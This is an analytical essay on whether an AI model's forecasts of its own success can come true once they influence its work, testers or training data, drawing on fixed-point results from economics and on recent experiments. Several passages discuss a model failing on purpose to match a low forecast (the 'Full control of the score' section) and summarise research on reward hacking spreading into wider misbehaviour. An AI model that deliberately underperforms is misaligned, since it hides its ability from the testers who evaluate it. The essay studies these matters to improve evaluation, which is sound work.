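Whether skipping questions lowers a score depends on the marking scheme. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested Gemma 3 27B on 500 multiple-choice questions that it could decline to answer. They added a pattern associated with high or low confidence to the model's internal activity. At the strongest low-confidence setting, the model declined 66.5% of the questions and got 59.2% of the rest right. At the strongest high-confidence setting, it declined 7.0% and got 53.7% of the rest right. It therefore answered about 20% of all the questions correctly at the first setting and about 50% at the second. With a point deducted for each wrong answer, however, it would have scored about 6 points per 100 questions at the first setting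 and 7 at the second. A written forecast might affect the model much less than this direct change to its internal activity.

*Nudgeability* (2026) tests something closer to a written forecast. The researchers interrupted a model's reasoning, inserted a sentence expressing confidence or doubt, and observed whether the model answered the problem itself or delegated it. Doubt led to more delegation, but the changes were only weakly related to which problems the model could solve. In 16 of 18 experiments, a sentence in the first person had at least as much effect as one attributed to an expert.

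Models also tend to stick to what they have already said. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, asked Gemma 3 12B to choose between two latitudes for a city, then gave it advice and let it answer again. It changed its answer 32.5% of the time when its first answer was hidden and 13.1% of the time when it was visible. The effect disappeared when the researchers attributed the visible answer to another model. A forecast may influence a model less than an earlier answer does, because repeating an answer is easy, while matching a forecast it would otherwise miss requires the model to change how well it does, for example by failing on purpose.

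Seeing earlier errors can lead a model to make more of them, even without a stated forecast. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, had models keep a running total over many turns and replaced their earlier answers with histories containing a chosen share of errors. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100, even very large models such as DeepSeek-V3. Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on were unaffected, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reasoning may protect accuracy from a discouraging context, although the reasoning models in *Nudgeability* still delegated more after a sentence expressing doubt.

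The closest experiment to a planted forecast is by You, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering*. They gave three small open models science questions to answer or pass to an expert for a penalty. In some runs, the prompt included the probability that the model's own answer was right, estimated from a separate run, and the expected score from consulting the expert. In the original version of the task, this information lowered the accuracy of the models' own answers by 5.6 to 35.6 percentage points, while unrelated text of the same length had much less effect. The researchers had calibrated the probabilities to the models' ordinary accuracy, so a large drop would have made them too high. But supplying the expert's expected score alone also lowered accuracy, so the probability may not have been the cause. The researchers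 also didn't vary the probability for a given question, so the experiment can't measure f.

### Testers or software act on the forecast

A forecast can determine which tasks a model gets. Barkan and colleagues warned models that they might have to solve a problem later, but only if they predicted success. A company might use such a rule to assign work.

A model can raise its success rate by attempting only the tasks it expects to solve, even though its chance of solving any particular task stays the same. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model forecasts a 90% chance of success on each of 50 tasks and 30% on each of another 50, and that it would solve 40 of the first group and 10 of the second. Its success rate is 50% if it attempts everything and 80% if it attempts only the first group. Skipping the second group also leaves the low forecasts untested, so if the model underestimated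 itself there, the error would never be corrected.

Software can also use a forecast to decide which model's answer counts. In another experiment by You and colleagues, eight models answered 2,000 trivia questions, and a simple rule chose between each model's answer and Qwen3-32B's by comparing the model's calibrated confidence with the expected score from consulting Qwen3-32B. With a correct answer worth one point, the rule scored 0.18 to 0.27 points more per question than the models' own choices. A rule that used only each model's average accuracy did at least as well, so the confidence estimates for individual questions added nothing. The researchers fixed all the answers beforehand, so the forecasts changed the final score without changing any model's performance.

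Giving a model extra help when its forecast is low pushes the result away from the forecast. Suppose a model has a 40% chance of solving a task on each attempt, and a tester allows a second attempt whenever the forecast is below 50%. If the attempts are independent, a forecast of 40% raises the chance of solving the task to 64%. If the model forecasts 64% instead, it gets only one attempt, and its chance stays at 40%.

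Stopping a run early because of a low forecast can make the forecast come true, since the run counts as a failure even if it would have succeeded. In the coding experiments by Kaddour and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.5's forecasts late in its attempts were too low on average, so stopping every run with a low forecast would have turned many successes into failures. No published experiment seems to have measured how testers change their time limits, tools or stopping decisions in response to self-forecasts.

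A forecast can influence the people who judge the result. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) had 162 people use one of six GPT or Claude models for three creative and writing tasks. Each person first read a description that presented the model accurately or as a stronger or weaker one. Before using the model, people who expected a stronger one rated it 5.46 on average on a seven-point scale of perceived intelligence, while those who expected a weaker one rated it 4.79. The gap narrowed with use but didn't close. The description had no effect on the quality of the finished work, which GPT-5 scored against fixed criteria. A forecast that judges can see might therefore shift ratings based on impressions towards the forecast result, but not scores based on fixed criteria. However, the descriptions came from the researchers, and people might trust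 a model's own forecast less.

### Published statements enter training data

Developers train language models on large amounts of public text, which includes predictions about AI systems. A published forecast of how a model will behave on a test could therefore influence later models and change their results on the same test. It cannot change the result it predicted.

In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues tested whether text about misbehaving AI makes models misbehave, an idea known as self-fulfilling misalignment. They compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters each, which differed only in what their training text contained about AI. For one model, the researchers filtered out most discussion of AI. For two others, they added synthetic documents, such as articles and stories, in which AI systems behave badly or well. These documents made up about 1% of the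 training text.

The researchers then asked each model whether it would choose an acceptable or a harmful option in situations such as designing its own successor. The documents covered some of these situations but not others. The table shows how often each model chose the harmful option.

| Training text | Situations covered by the documents | Other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
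| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Training on documents about good behaviour had a large effect, even in situations the documents didn't cover. Training on documents about bad behaviour had a small effect, limited to the situations they covered, perhaps because ordinary text already contains plenty of such material. All four models then went through the same further training as assistants. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on documents about good behaviour still chose the harmful option less often than the one trained on ordinary text (9% compared with 34%). The model trained on documents about bad behaviour also chose it less often than the one trained on ordinary text, the opposite of what self-fulfilling misalignment would produce.

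*Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes a related 2025 result about how a model interprets its own behaviour. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found that a model that learns to cheat on its training tasks can start to misbehave more widely. The wider misbehaviour disappeared when they also trained the model on documents that broke the link between this kind of cheating and bad behaviour in general.

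These experiments support the idea that training text can influence a model's behaviour, but a single forecast would make up far less than 1% of that text. The results also come from text about behaviour, not ability. A prediction that a model will solve 70% of a set of mathematics problems does not teach its successor any mathematics, though it might affect how readily the successor gives up. Text can change a model's behaviour even when it is about someone else. When Wu and colleagues presented their training sentences as another person's thoughts, the trained belief still spread to other kinds of response, at about three-quarters or more of its original strength. Training a model directly on its own forecasts would concentrate this influence much more.

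### Measuring the response function

Asking a model how it would have done without a forecast may not reveal the forecast's effect, because models answer this kind of question badly, as Christian and Mazor (2026) found in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*. They gave GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B 65 scenarios that called for a yes-or-no decision about a person, such as whether to approve a loan. They compared each model's decision when the prompt included the person's race and gender with its decision when the prompt left them out. They measured the gap in log-odds, a scale on which an increase of 3.85 turns a 50% chance of "yes" into 98%.

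| Instruction to a model that knew race and gender | Average gap, GPT-4.1 | Average gap, Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.85 | 1.34 |
| Decide as if it didn't know them | 9.24 | 5.46 |
| Consider only a version without them | 7.25 | 3.81 |

Both instructions left the decisions further from those the model made without the information. Showing the model the answer of a fresh copy that had never received the information worked better. Both models mostly adopted the copy's answer, and the gap fell below its starting value. The study concerns decisions, not test scores, but it suggests that a tester should measure performance without a forecast by running the model without one. It also suggests that honest forecasts are difficult, because to choose one, a model has to predict how it would perform after each forecast it might make, which is another hypothetical question about itself.

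Researchers could measure f by randomly assigning runs to five conditions, with each task appearing equally often in each:

- no forecast, but a neutral sentence of similar length
- the model's own forecast, collected in a separate run
- a planted forecast of 30%
- a planted forecast of 60%
- a planted forecast of 90%

Each run would start in a new conversation, and the forecast would appear as something the model had said earlier, because models seem less likely to stick to statements attributed to others. The neutral sentence is needed because any added text can affect the result. In *Nudgeability*, a neutral sentence usually had little effect but lowered Qwen3-32B's rate of delegation by 31 points on one set of questions. If time, tools and grading are the same in every run, the results show only the effect of the model reading the forecast. To measure the effect on testers, researchers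 would show them the planted forecasts and hide the forecasts from the model.

Some studies already use parts of this design. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) uses one prompt that asks a model to solve a problem and another that asks it to state its confidence first. Comparing scores under these prompts would show the average effect of making a forecast, but only planted forecasts can show how the score depends on the number forecast.

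The table gives invented results for such an experiment.

| Condition | Success rate (invented) |
|---|---|
| No forecast | 50% |
| Model's own forecast (average 70%) | 51% |
| Planted 30% | 47% |
| Planted 60% | 50% |
| Planted 90% | 53% |

The slope is the change in the success rate divided by the change in the forecast. Between the lowest and highest planted forecasts, it is (0.53 − 0.47) / (0.90 − 0.30) = 0.10. Raising the forecast by 10 points therefore raises the success rate by 1 point. With equal numbers of runs, fitting a straight line to all three planted conditions gives the same slope, and the line is

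f(p) = 0.44 + 0.10p.

The middle condition shows whether a straight line fits. If a forecast of 60% had led to a success rate of 40%, the slope would still be 0.10, but the line would describe f poorly.

Detecting a slope this small takes many runs. Let a and b be the true success rates after planted forecasts of 30% and 90%. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of independent runs needed in each condition is about

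n = 7.85 × [a(1 − a) + b(1 − b)] / (b − a)².

With a = 0.47 and b = 0.53, this gives about 1,090 runs per condition, or 5,450 for all five. Detecting a slope of 0.05 would take about 4,360 runs per condition, and a slope of 0.30 only about 120. Detecting the one-point difference between the model's own forecast and no forecast would take about 39,000 runs per condition. Planted forecasts need fewer runs because they can be much further apart than the forecasts a model would normally make.

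Comparing runs on the same task can reduce the number of runs needed, because it removes the variation caused by differences in task difficulty. If the model had a 10% chance of success on half the tasks and 90% on the rest, about 390 runs per condition would be enough to detect the same six-point difference. But a forecast may have less effect on tasks that the model nearly always solves or nearly always fails, so tasks of medium difficulty are likely to be more informative.

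Repeating a few tasks many times is a poor substitute for using a large set of tasks. Running 34 tasks 32 times each would give 1,088 runs per condition, but the effect might differ on other tasks. To allow for this, researchers can calculate the margin of error by repeatedly resampling whole tasks, much as Kumaran, Daw and colleagues did with questions. They should also record skipped tasks separately from wrong answers. A model that skips more tasks after a low forecast would have a positive slope if skipped tasks counted as failures, but might have a flat or negative one if wrong answers lost points.

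## When a self-forecast can be true, and when it is stable

A tester who has measured the response function f can work out which forecasts, if any, would come true. If f is continuous (has no jumps), at least one forecast would. If the success rate always changes by clearly less than the forecast does, exactly one would, and repeatedly correcting the forecast leads to it. The first result entered economics in 1954 as an answer to the argument that public forecasts of social events are self-defeating.

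### The problem in economics

Morgenstern's argument involves an infinite regress. Suppose a forecaster publishes a price and traders react, which moves the actual price. The forecaster can publish a new forecast that allows for this reaction, but traders then react to the new forecast, and so on without end. Grunberg and Modigliani (1965), in *Reflexive Prediction*, describe this regress as the original reason to believe correct public prediction might be impossible.

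The economists Grunberg and Modigliani had already answered the argument in *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954). They distinguished private predictions, which cannot affect events, from public ones, which can, and asked when a public prediction would come true despite its effect.

Their example was a commodity market. A published price forecast P changes the price suppliers expect, which affects the actual price p. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, summarises the model as p = R(P), where R plays the same role as f. Grunberg and Modigliani showed that if R is continuous and bounded, at least one forecast equals the price it leads to.

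*Some Comments on the Problem of Self-Affecting Predictions* (Rochberg, 1967) reproduces Grunberg and Modigliani's modest conclusion that continuity and boundedness are sufficient but not necessary for a correct public prediction. Their proof assumes that the forecaster could make a correct private prediction, and they thought that most of the difficulty lay in making that private prediction.

### Simon's election argument

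Herbert Simon published a similar proof for election forecasts in the same year. Perdomo notes that Simon had learned of the problem from Friedrich Hayek. An election forecast can win votes for the candidate it puts ahead (a bandwagon effect) or the one it puts behind (an underdog effect). Either effect can make a forecast wrong, even if it would have been right had nobody seen it.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner present Simon's argument as a drawing exercise:

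1. Draw a square. The horizontal axis is the share of the vote that the forecast gives a candidate, from 0% to 100%, and the vertical axis is the share the candidate then receives.
2. Draw the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right. A forecast is correct if its result lies on this line.
3. Mark the result of forecasting 0%. The candidate can't receive less than 0%, so this point is on or above the diagonal.
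4. Mark the result of forecasting 100%. The candidate can't receive more than 100%, so this point is on or below the diagonal.
5. Join the two points without lifting the pencil or leaving the square. The line has to touch the diagonal somewhere, and the forecast at that place is correct.

The fifth step requires the result to vary continuously with the forecast. If a tiny change in the forecast could move the result by a large amount, the curve could jump over the diagonal without touching it.

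Suppose 52% of voters intend to vote for a candidate, and she loses half a point for every point above 50% that the forecast gives her. If the pollster publishes 52%, she receives 51%. If the pollster publishes 51⅓%, she loses two-thirds of a point and receives 51⅓%, so the forecast is correct. If there were a bandwagon effect instead, and she gained half a point for every point above 50%, the correct forecast would be 54%, because publishing it would gain her two points. The pollster can therefore be right in both cases, but only by publishing a number other than the 52% the survey found.

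The same drawing works for a self-forecast, with the forecast probability p on one axis and the true probability of success f(p) on the other. The difference f(p) − p is at least zero when p = 0 and at most zero when p = 1, so if f is continuous, the difference is zero for some p, and that forecast is true. This is the one-dimensional case of Brouwer's fixed point theorem. If the model instead assigns a probability to every total score from 0 to 100, the proof requires the general theorem, which covers any continuous function from a closed, bounded, convex set to itself.

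### Objections to continuity

The mathematician Karl Egil Aubert objected that Simon was wrong to use continuous quantities, because votes come in whole numbers. The line in the drawing is therefore a row of separate dots, which can pass from one side of the diagonal to the other without touching it. Aubert also thought that mathematics alone couldn't establish what is possible in society, and that the proof was unnecessary because some published election forecasts had come true.

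In *Spurious Mathematical Modelling*, Aubert (1984) also objects more broadly to borrowed mathematics, arguing that social scientists may be tempted to imitate physics for its prestige and that citing a deep theorem is an effective way to silence a colleague. In 1998, John Barrow repeated the objection about discrete choices in a letter to a newspaper. He was replying to Steven Durlauf, who had reviewed Barrow's book *Impossibility* and claimed that this criticism "completely misses the point" about self-consistent prediction.

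Brouwer's theorem does not cover whole-number forecasts, as Aubert and Barrow point out. Suppose a model solves 51 of 100 problems after any forecast of 50 or less, and 50 problems after any higher forecast. No whole-number forecast is correct, but forecasts of 50 and 51 each miss by only one problem.

Some forecast is always nearly correct if the result has no large jumps. Suppose that raising the forecast by one problem never changes the result by more than m problems. The result minus the forecast then changes by at most m + 1 at each step. This gap is zero or above when the forecast is zero, and zero or below when the forecast is every problem, so it must reach or cross zero between two neighbouring forecasts. At least one of them misses by no more than (m + 1)/2. In an election with millions of voters, an error of a few votes is negligible.

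The objection is even weaker when the forecast is a probability, because the chance of success can take any value between 0 and 1, even though each attempt either succeeds or fails. A model that states whole percentages may be unable to state the fixed point exactly. But if changing the forecast by one point changes the chance of success by less than one point, rounding the fixed point to the nearest percentage point leaves an error of less than one point.

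Large jumps are a more serious problem. *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023) reports that the 1954 results survived several attacks on their logic and mathematics, but that Henshel (1995) and others considered continuous reactions unrealistic and concluded that the results rarely apply. The doubt it reports is about how people react, which no theorem can settle. Each voter's decision is all or nothing, but the total can still change gradually if voters switch at different forecasts. Software that applies one cut-off to every forecast produces no such smoothing.

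Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, also found limits in richer models of markets under uncertainty. Even in otherwise well-behaved economies, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it uses only a very narrow class of data.

### Conditions for a single, stable fixed point

Brouwer's theorem has weak requirements, but it guarantees only that a fixed point exists. The textbook *Economic Networks* (2022) points out that the fixed point may not be unique or stable.

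A second condition, that the success rate always changes by less than the forecast does, ensures that there is at most one fixed point. If forecasts of 0.4 and 0.7 were both true once made, raising the forecast from 0.4 to 0.7 would raise the success rate by the same amount, which the condition rules out.

Banach's fixed point theorem gives a way to find a fixed point, which is a forecast p that equals the success rate f(p) it produces. Suppose there is a number L below 1 such that any change in the forecast changes the success rate by at most L times as much. Then f has exactly one fixed point. A forecaster can start with any forecast, replace it with the success rate it produces, and repeat. Each revision multiplies the distance from the fixed point by L or less, so the forecasts converge on it.

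Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a version of this result for machine learning, where a developer repeatedly retrains a model on data that its previous version influenced. Retraining converges if the data respond weakly enough to changes in the model, relative to how sharply the loss penalises a poor fit. For a single probability forecast scored by Brier loss, their condition reduces to L < 1.

Even when influence isn't below one-for-one everywhere, a particular fixed point can be stable. Let s be the slope of f at the fixed point p*. For a forecast close to p*,

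f(p) − p* ≈ s(p − p*).

Each revision therefore multiplies a small error by about s. If s is between −1 and 1, the error shrinks and the fixed point is stable. If s is above 1 or below −1, the error grows. A negative slope also makes successive forecasts alternate between too high and too low. (The literature on performative prediction calls every fixed point "performatively stable", including those from which revision moves away.)

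A correct forecast can exist even if repeated revision never reaches it. Suppose the underdog effect in the election example is three times as strong, so that the candidate loses 1.5 points for every point above 50% in the forecast. The correct forecast is then 50.8%. If the pollster publishes the survey result of 52%, the candidate receives 49%. A revised forecast of 49% would give her 53.5%, and a forecast of 53.5% would give her 46.75%. The slope is −1.5, so each revision makes the error 1.5 times as large.

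The philosopher Roger Buck confused the existence of a correct forecast with convergence to one. He took the 1954 theorem to mean that correct public prediction is possible if successive corrected forecasts converge. Grunberg and Modigliani call this a tempting mistake. Their theorem also guarantees a correct forecast in the strong underdog example, where the corrected forecasts never converge.

Smaller corrections would solve the pollster's problem. If the pollster moves only halfway from 52% towards the resulting 49%, the next forecast is 50.5%, and the ones after that are about 50.9% and 50.8%. In general, a forecaster who makes only a fraction α of each correction multiplies the error by

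1 − α(1 − s).

With s = −1.5 and α = 0.5, the multiplier is −0.25, so the error shrinks quickly. A small enough positive α makes the error shrink for any slope below 1, however negative. If the slope is above 1, the multiplier is above 1 for every positive α, so a smaller α only slows the forecast's movement away from the fixed point.

Palacio-Vera finds the same pattern in a model where people revise their expectations. In one version, everybody does the opposite of what they expect others to do, like drivers avoiding the busier of two roads. If they correct their last error in full, the slope is −1 and the traffic swings back and forth forever, but the swings die out if they correct only part of it.

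### A weak influence

Suppose a model's response function is

f(p) = 0.64 + 0.2p.

Suppose a model that forecasts a success rate of p achieves a success rate of 0.64 + 0.2p. Raising the forecast by 10 points then raises the success rate by 2 points, perhaps because the model works more persistently after an optimistic forecast. The forecast equals the success rate at the fixed point, where p = 0.64 + 0.2p, which gives p = 0.64/0.8 = 0.8. If the model first forecasts 0.5, its success rate is 0.74. Revising the forecast to 0.74 raises the success rate to 0.788, and revising it to 0.788 raises the success rate to about 0.798. Further revisions approach 0.8, with each one removing four-fifths of the remaining error.

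In a real test, sampling error would soon become larger than the error that revision is meant to remove. After two revisions, the forecast is 1.2 points from the fixed point. Measuring a success rate of 80% to within 1.2 points with 95% confidence takes about 4,300 runs, so a tester with a few hundred runs could stop after the first or second revision.

A tester who has fitted a straight line to the results of planted forecasts can calculate the fixed point directly, without revising the forecast. In the invented experiment with forecasts of 30%, 60% and 90%, the fitted line was f(p) = 0.44 + 0.10p, so the fixed point is 0.44/0.90, or about 49%. The model's own forecast averaged 70%. The difference is mostly ordinary overconfidence, since reading the forecast moved the success rate by only about a point.

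The one-for-one condition would fail across that whole range only if influence were very strong, with success rates after planted forecasts of 30% and 90% differing by at least 60 points. But a tester who compares only these two forecasts could miss a short interval between them where the success rate changes faster than the forecast. If the success rate were 40% after every forecast up to 55% and 70% after every forecast from 65%, the average slope would be 0.5 between 30% and 90% but 3 between 55% and 65%.

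### More than one fixed point

Oesterheld and colleagues give an example with three fixed points. A newspaper's AI system publishes the probability that a bank will suffer a run, and readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. The probability of a run after a forecast of p is

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

The product is zero when p is 0.1, 0.6 or 0.9, so each of these forecasts is true once made. The slopes there are 0.4, 1.225 and 0.64, so 0.1 and 0.9 are stable and 0.6 is unstable. The table shows what happens if the newspaper starts slightly below or above 0.6 and keeps replacing its forecast with the probability that the forecast produces.

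| Revisions made | Starting at 0.55 | Starting at 0.65 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.550 | 0.650 |
| 1 | 0.538 | 0.660 |
| 2 | 0.523 | 0.672 |
| 3 | 0.505 | 0.687 |
| 10 | 0.223 | 0.827 |

The first sequence ends at 0.1 and the second at 0.9. The forecasts change slowly at first, because the slope at 0.6 is only a little above 1. A newspaper that made two or three revisions might conclude that its forecasts had nearly settled, when they were still far from their final values.

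A self-forecast could have a similar response function if a model gave up on tasks after a pessimistic forecast and kept working after an optimistic one. The effect would have to be strong, because f must have a slope of at least 1 somewhere between any two fixed points. Nobody has measured f closely enough to rule this out in current models.

Multiple fixed points would make accurate forecasts misleading. Suppose a model forecast a 10% chance of success on each of many similar tasks and succeeded on 10% of them. It would be perfectly calibrated, but a tester would have no reason to suspect that it would have succeeded on 90% of them after forecasting 90%. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare this kind of situation to an echo chamber, because the data that a forecast produces never contradict it. To discover the other fixed point, the tester would have to give the model a different forecast.

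### A threshold with no fixed point

Now suppose that a tester gives a model extra tools only if it forecasts a success rate below 50%. With the tools it succeeds 70% of the time, and without them 30%. The response function is

- f(p) = 0.7 if p is below 0.5
- f(p) = 0.3 if p is 0.5 or more.

If any forecast below 0.5 leads to a success rate of 0.7, and any other forecast leads to 0.3, no forecast can be true. The actual rate is always at least 20 percentage points from the forecast. If the model uses each result as its next forecast, its forecasts will alternate between 0.7 and 0.3. Even a model that knew exactly how its forecast affects its success rate could not find a correct one.

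*Correct Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules in Performative Prediction* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2026) gives almost the same example. An authority intervenes whenever the forecast probability of an event exceeds 0.5. The event has a probability of 0.8 without the intervention and 0.25 with it, so every forecast is wrong. The paper compares this to forecasts of Covid-19 cases, where predicting few cases means no lockdown and therefore many cases, while predicting many leads to a lockdown and few cases.

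A threshold does not always remove the fixed point. In the earlier example, the tester allows a second attempt when the forecast is below 50%, which raises the chance of solving a task from 40% to 64%. That rule has no fixed point either. But if the tester lowered the threshold to 30%, a forecast of 40% would be true because it would not lead to a second attempt. When help goes to systems with low forecasts, the fixed point disappears only if the threshold is above the success rate without help and no higher than the success rate with it.

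When help goes to systems with high forecasts, a threshold can create an extra fixed point instead. If the model received the tools only for forecasts of 50% or more, forecasts of 30% and 70% would both come true, and both would be stable because f is flat on either side of the threshold. f has fixed points despite its jump, which is why Grunberg and Modigliani called continuity sufficient but not necessary for a fixed point.

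A tester can remove the jump by replacing the threshold with a lottery. If the model receives the tools with probability 1 − p, its success rate is

f(p) = 0.7(1 − p) + 0.3p = 0.7 − 0.4p.

The fixed point is 0.5, and it is stable because the slope there is −0.4. Repeatedly revising a forecast of 0.7 gives 0.42, 0.532 and 0.487. The fixed point is stable only if the lottery is gradual enough. If the chance of receiving the tools fell from 100% at a forecast of 0.4 to zero at a forecast of 0.6, the fixed point would still be 0.5, but the slope there would be −2 and repeated revision would move the forecast away from it.

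### Full control of the score

A system that can fail on purpose could make many different forecasts true. Suppose it can solve 80 of the 100 problems on a test and knows which ones. If it forecasts 30, it can solve 30 and leave the rest. On a single task that it would solve 80% of the time, it could produce a success rate of 30% by making a real attempt with probability 0.375 and otherwise failing deliberately. A system that always did this would have the response function

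- f(p) = p if p is 0.8 or less
- f(p) = 0.8 if p is above 0.8.

Every forecast from 0 to 0.8 is a fixed point. Such a system could be perfectly calibrated at any of these levels, so a forecast that came true would show only that its ability was at least that high. A forecast above 0.8 would fail because the system cannot score above its ability.

Below 0.8, the slope is exactly 1. If the system changes its forecast from 0.30 to 0.35, its success rate also changes to 0.35, and neither returns to 0.30. So none of these fixed points is stable, although revision doesn't move the forecast further away from them either.

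Palacio-Vera describes a social version of this case. If everybody does what they expect others to do, as depositors do in a bank run, any forecast comes true if people fully believe it. The outcome then depends entirely on expectations, so a forecaster may be able to predict it correctly in public even when no correct private prediction is possible. A self-forecast differs because the system has an ability that the tester wants to measure, and the forecast can hide that ability.

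Real systems probably have less than full control, since an overconfident model would miss its target. Suppose a system can move its success rate nine-tenths of the way from its ability of 0.8 down to its forecast, so that for forecasts up to 0.8

f(p) = 0.08 + 0.9p.

In theory this restores a single, stable fixed point at 0.8, but a tester could easily miss it in practice. A forecast of 0.3 would lead to a success rate of 0.35, and the tester would need about 350 runs to measure that rate to within five points. Small errors in the tester's estimate of f would also shift the apparent fixed point considerably. If the estimate were one point too low throughout, the fixed point would appear to be 0.7.

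### Finding a true forecast

Even when a fixed point exists, a system may be unable to find it. In *Predictability and Reflexivity* (1986), Grunberg still claimed only that a correct alternative to most self-defeating predictions exists conceptually. Palacio-Vera points out that the forecaster in the 1954 model needs to know every equation in it, including how strongly suppliers will believe the forecast, and so might never find the correct forecast. Perdomo makes a similar point about both 1954 papers and offers a method that learns from observed results, although its forecasts are partly random.

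To choose a true forecast without trying any out, an AI system would need to know its ability on the task, how reading the forecast would affect its work, and how testers or software would respond. An error in any of these carries over to the forecast. Suppose the true response function is 0.64 + 0.2p, but the system overestimates its success rate by 8 points at every p and believes the function is 0.72 + 0.2p. It would honestly forecast 0.9, the fixed point of the function it believes in, but its true success rate would be 0.82. The forecast would be too high by the same 8 points.

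The same holds for any response function f. If a system correctly solves for a fixed point of its estimate of f, its forecast error equals the error in that estimate at the forecast value. Current models are badly overconfident even when they forecast in a separate run, where the forecast is a private prediction in Grunberg and Modigliani's sense. Private prediction is still the larger difficulty for these models, unless reading the forecast has a very strong effect on their performance.

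Testers of AI systems have one advantage over economists and pollsters. An election happens once, but a tester can run the same model on the same tasks many times, with a different planted forecast each time. The tester can also use the crossing argument as a search method:

1. Find one forecast that turns out too low and another that turns out too high. If f is continuous, there is a fixed point between them.
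2. Plant the forecast halfway between the two and measure the success rate.
3. Keep the half of the range that still has a forecast that is too low at one end and one that is too high at the other, and repeat.

In the invented experiment, the planted forecast of 30% was too low, since the model succeeded 47% of the time, and the forecast of 60% was too high, since it succeeded 50% of the time. The next forecast to try is 45%. According to the fitted line, the model would then succeed 48.5% of the time, so this forecast is also too low and the fixed point must lie between 45% and 60%.

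Unlike repeated revision, this search works even when a steep negative slope makes the fixed point unstable. It also reveals a jump like the one in the tool example, where the range would keep shrinking around 50% but the success rates at its two ends would stay near 70% and 30%.

Each step takes hundreds of runs, and the answer holds only for that model, that mix of tasks and that way of using the forecast. A longer time limit or a new tool could change f and move the fixed point. The search relies on the tester's measurements, so a model that was given the resulting number and repeated it would make a true forecast even if it could not estimate its own ability.

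## What to forecast when there is no fixed point, or more than one

When no single forecast would come true, a system can still be right on average by varying its forecasts from task to task. When several would, the system can honestly give any of them, so the tester has to choose one or ask a different question.

### Randomised forecasts

Take the earlier threshold rule, under which a model succeeds 70% of the time after forecasts below 50%, when it gets extra tools, and 30% of the time otherwise. Now suppose the model tosses a coin before each task and forecasts 0.49 after heads and 0.51 after tails. It gets the tools on half the tasks, so its overall success rate is

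0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.5,

which is also its average forecast. Each forecast is still wrong, because the model succeeds on 70% of the tasks where it says 0.49 and 30% of those where it says 0.51.

Whether these forecasts count as calibrated depends on how the tester groups them. If one bin runs from 0.45 to 0.55, the expected calibration error is zero. With the usual ten equal bins, the boundary at 0.5 separates the two forecasts and the error is 0.21. The forecasts also rank the tasks in the wrong order. Their AUROC is 0.30, so anyone who knew the rule would do better by taking the lower forecast to predict success.

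The average forecast depends on the tester's threshold as well as on the model. If the tester raised the threshold to 60%, the model could forecast 0.59 on just under three-quarters of the tasks and 0.61 on the rest. Its average forecast and overall success rate would both be about 0.6, even though its success rates with and without the tools had not changed.

### Calibration against any sequence of outcomes

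Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, treat forecasting as a game against Nature, meaning whatever determines the outcomes. If the forecaster follows a fixed rule with no randomness, the forecasts will be miscalibrated on a sequence in which the event happens exactly when the rule gives a forecast below 0.5. Foster and Vohra proved that a randomised method can avoid this, bringing its stated probabilities arbitrarily close to the observed frequencies in the long run, whatever sequence Nature picks.

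Their proof assumes that Nature picks the sequence at the start. Gupta and Ramdas (2022) explain in *Faster online calibration without randomization* that later work often lets Nature react to everything the forecaster does except the current random draw. They also prove that the error generally shrinks no faster than 1/√T over T forecasts, so halving the error takes four times as many forecasts.

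A self-forecast that the tester reads before the test breaks this assumption. The tester sees whether the model drew 0.49 or 0.51 and hands out the tools accordingly. If the tester knew only that the model was choosing at random between the two, both forecasts would lead to the same decision and the same success rate. Once the tester sees the draw, randomising cannot make either forecast true. The model can be calibrated only in a weaker sense that pools nearby forecasts.

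### Defensive forecasting

A forecaster can guarantee this weaker kind of calibration without randomizing its forecasts, however the outcomes respond to them. *Defensive forecasting* (Vovk, Takemura and Shafer, 2005) proposed a method for this. *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (Perdomo and Recht, 2025) describes the method as working "not by prognostication but by correcting past mistakes".

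The method comes from a betting game. Before each forecast, a sceptic announces a stake s(p) for every forecast p that the forecaster might make. If the forecaster then says p and the outcome is y (1 or 0), the sceptic gains s(p)(y − p). A positive stake is a bet that the forecast is too low, and a negative stake is a bet that it is too high. If the stake varies continuously with p, the forecaster always has a safe choice:

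- If the stake is positive for every p, forecast 1, because y − 1 cannot be positive.
- If the stake is negative for every p, forecast 0, because y − 0 cannot be negative.
- Otherwise the stake is zero for some p, so forecast that p.

The sceptic therefore never makes money. *Predictions as statements and decisions* gives a more general version of this result and credits it to Akimichi Takemura. A sceptic who used the forecaster's past errors to choose bets would profit from poor calibration, so a forecaster who never loses to such a sceptic must be well calibrated in the long run. The third step applies Simon's crossing argument to the stake instead of the response function f. Only the stake has to be continuous, so f can jump at a threshold.

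Perdomo describes a version of the method called K29, which calculates the stake from the forecaster's record. For each possible forecast p, it adds up the past errors (outcome minus forecast), giving more weight to errors made at forecasts near p. The table shows the results when an error made at forecast p′ gets the weight 1 − |p − p′| and the model always succeeds with the tools and always fails without them.

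| Task | Forecast | Result | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | Failure | −1.00 |
| 2 | 0.00 | Success | +1.00 |
| 3 | 0.50 | Failure | −0.50 |
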